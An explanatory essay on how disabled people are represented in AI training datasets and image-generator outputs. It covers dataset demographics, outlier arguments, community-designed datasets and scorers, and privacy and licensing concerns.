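Of the unshared datasets, 69.2% reported at least one of age, gender or race, compared with 57.1% of the downloadable ones. A reported attribute could still be unusable; the race column in one spreadsheet contained a "1" for every participant, with no explanation.

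The 89 datasets that included ages covered 6,050 people, with an average age of 43.6. Almost half of the datasets included someone aged 65 or over, so these collections usefully supplement general AI datasets, which often include few older people. But ages varied greatly by type of disability.

| Community | Age | Women and girls, average share per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | Few older adults | 33.1% |
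| Developmental disabilities | Few older adults; 85.7% of datasets include a child | 27.9% |
| Learning disabilities | Few older adults; every dataset includes a child | Under half in many datasets |
| Vision | Few children; two-thirds of datasets give no ages | 50.2% |
| Hearing | Few children; average age about 28; most datasets give no ages | Not stated separately |
| Mobility | Few children | Not stated separately |

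A developer who needs data from older autistic people or deaf children would therefore find little. Hearing loss becomes more common with age, so the low average age in the hearing datasets is also a serious gap.

Across the 103 datasets with gender information, men and boys averaged 60.1% of contributors, and only one dataset reported anyone as neither male nor female. Whether the autism datasets include too few women and girls depends on the reference population. Their share is higher than the 20% implied by a common estimate, cited by Kamikubo and colleagues, of four diagnosed males for every female. However, clinicians may miss autism in women and girls who hide their traits, in which case a dataset that matched the diagnosed population would underrepresent them too.

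The review provides almost no usable information about race. Nine of its 190 datasets reported race, eight from US institutions and one from the UK, and their categories were too inconsistent to compare. Researchers cannot use these records to count, for example, the Black autistic women in the full collection. The collection was also incomplete, ended in 2021, and lacked companies' private data, which the reviewers could not access.

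### Why a higher headcount can still misrepresent

LibriStutter, an influential dataset of stuttered English, contains recordings of 50 people, none of whom stutters. Its makers added artificial stutters to fluent speech. Someone who counted its stuttered clips would wrongly conclude that people who stutter are very well represented in it.

Data from real people can also be too narrow. In *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes testing software for self-driving cars in 2015. She tested how the models responded to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. Every model would have driven through the intersection and hit the friend. The developers said that the models needed more data about wheelchair users. Treviranus later tested versions that had this data, and they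 made the same decision with greater confidence.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts by treating every possible share of backward movers as equally likely, then sees ten wheelchair users cross a road, all moving forwards. It would give the next wheelchair user a 1 in 12 chance of moving backwards. After 10,000 examples that all move forwards, the chance would be 1 in 10,002. Wheelchair users would be much better represented by headcount, but the prediction for Treviranus's friend, who moves backwards, would be much worse. Treviranus's account is a recollection without published measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

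Too many examples of one disability can also distort what a model produces. A research engineer told Moharana and colleagues that a very early version of one model showed people with cerebral palsy and people in wheelchairs too often. The engineer traced this to specific training data but did not try to change it, because that was complicated. Adding more of the same data would have raised the number of disabled people in the dataset but made the imbalance worse.

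This account is stronger evidence about training data than tests of a model's output, because the engineer looked at the data. Such tests do find a similar pattern. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked two image generators for a "person with a disability" and compared the results with pictures of specific disabilities. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity was:

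| Compared with pictures of | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the larger test of 17 generators described earlier, Lichtenberg and colleagues found that the two clusters of pictures dominated by wheelchairs were also the least varied. Older white women appeared 11.4 times as often in pictures of a "disabled" person as in pictures whose prompts mentioned no impairment.

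These results do not establish the composition of the training data. If 40% of the photographs captioned "disabled" showed wheelchairs and the rest were split among a dozen conditions, a generator that favours the most typical picture could draw a wheelchair nearly every time. Deaf people may also be well represented in photographs whose captions do not mention deafness. Developers can also change the output after training, and DALL·E 3 rewrites users' prompts before generating an image.

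### Treviranus's argument about outliers

Treviranus generalizes from cases like her friend's by asking her audience to imagine a chart on which each dot represents one person's needs. Most dots cluster in the middle, but disabled people's dots lie far from the middle and from one another, so a model has few similar examples to learn from for each disabled person.

Treviranus concludes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024) that even "full and fair proportional representation" would leave disabled people without statistical power. Her argument has influenced policy in Canada, where she chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). That standard defines "statistical discrimination". OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) builds on the definition and describes an outlier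 as a person whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples a model learns from.

The argument against proportional sampling is sound. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a particular way of speaking. A proportional sample of 100,000 people would include ten of them, and a speech recogniser that failed for all ten could still work for 99.99% of the sample. A sample of a million would include 100 of them, but they would still count for only 0.01% of the average that developers usually try to improve.

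Targeted collection changes both numbers. If the developer recruits 500 people who speak this way and gives their recordings extra weight, errors on their speech affect the average much more. A model can also learn a separate pattern for a small group if the group's data look different and include enough examples, so Treviranus goes too far when she writes that conclusions from statistical analysis hold only for the average. In the CLIP tests described earlier, five example pictures of each object almost closed the accuracy gap between blind people's equipment and other objects, at least when the object was shown alone.

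Targeted collection requires the developer to know whom to recruit. The car developers targeted wheelchair users but still missed a woman who travels backwards. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* similarly argues that disability has so many forms and degrees that a balanced training set is hard to assemble. Targeted collection therefore works best for communities that someone has identified and can reach. People outside those communities need other protection, such as a system that adapts to the individual user or refers unfamiliar cases to a person.

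Treviranus has tried another remedy, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve so that a model learns less from the many people who resemble one another and more from those at the edges. She describes it as a very early model and gives no figures. It may help a model make better use of unusual examples, but it cannot supply missing ones.

### Datasets that begin with a disabled community

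Researchers call a dataset *disability-first* if they design it to serve a disabled community from the start, instead of adding disabled people to a general collection later. One example is ORBIT, the set of phone videos used in the CLIP tests, which shows the things blind and low-vision people use and how they film them.

Speech projects recruit in a similar way. AS-70 contains Mandarin recordings of 72 adults who stutter. Its annotators did not stutter, but a researcher who does reviewed their work. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, collects speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. Recruiting by condition can produce enough recordings of a rare way of speaking for a model to learn from, but the mix of people reflects the project's recruitment targets, so it can't be used to estimate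 how common each condition is.

Three disability organisations have chosen how they want AI to portray their communities. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, and the other two represent people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. Each put together a library of 400 real photographs, sorted into themes such as education and work.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how researchers used these libraries to judge AI-generated pictures:

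1. They took 100 descriptions of photographs from each library and gave each description to three image generators, aiming for 300 pictures per community.
2. The community's designated lead rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it represented the community.
3. The researchers trained a separate model, or "Community Scorer", to predict each lead's ratings.
4. They tested it on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same lead had also rated.

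The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the new pictures matched the lead's. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Community | Community Scorer | Best existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| People with vision impairments, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| People with dwarfism, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People with dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 |

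The scorers did better than the strongest general-purpose alternative for all three communities, but the tests were too small to rule out chance. They were clearly better than the same AI model without the community's ratings. That model kept 95–100% of the pictures the leads had rated as bad, while the scorers kept 20–50%. The scorers also kept 69–90% of the good pictures.

A few hundred ratings made a measurable difference, which is some evidence that statistical methods can work for small groups. However, each scorer reflects one person's ratings. The leads had consulted their communities, but the ratings don't separately record the views of members who disagreed. The lead for the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated some pictures twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54.

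The libraries show how communities want to be seen, which can differ from how their members typically live. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of blind students and workers because many people in Kenya think educating blind children is pointless. Such pictures may be what an image generator needs, but counting them would overstate how many blind Kenyans have jobs.

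### Surveillance, and who controls the data

The more detail a dataset records about disability, the easier it is to identify the people in it. In a city of 400,000, for example, one person in 1,000 might have a certain condition, one in ten might be in a certain age band and one in 40 might have been born in a certain country. If these traits are unrelated, about one resident would have all three. Anyone who knew these three facts about that person could identify them in the data even if their name had been removed.

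In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), disability human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that some groups are too small and varied for representative data to be achievable. The promised benefit of collecting more data is therefore uncertain, while the risks are easier to see. People can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, and rare information may be the most exposed. Pressure to collect more data could also lead providers of essential services to demand unnecessary details from people who cannot go elsewhere.

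Her objection is strongest against compulsory or open-ended collection and weaker against projects in which adults volunteer recordings for a stated purpose, especially where there is evidence that the recordings help. She also accepts that disabled people should have a say in how others use their data, though in practice they rarely do. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cripping AI* that developers often limit disabled people to supplying training data or commenting on finished systems.

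One response is to let communities set the terms for using their images. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped the three organisations with photograph libraries write their own licences. The organisations had reason to be careful, because people have used image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. After interviews and a 90-minute class on copyright, each organisation chose one of two standard licences as a base and could add clauses on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses such as surveillance or pornography, and community values.

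The process gave the organisations more control than they would have had if the researchers had picked a licence for them. But their contracts with the project already called for them to release the finished datasets openly, so the licences only set the terms for sharing the photographs. Choksi and colleagues also report continuing concerns about monitoring and enforcement. A small charity is unlikely to discover that a distant company has trained a model on its photographs, and could hardly afford to sue if it did.

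A community could keep the photographs on its own computers, test developers' models there, and publish only the results, withholding any based on very few people. The community would need money and technical staff to do this, and developers could not use the photographs for training without a further agreement.
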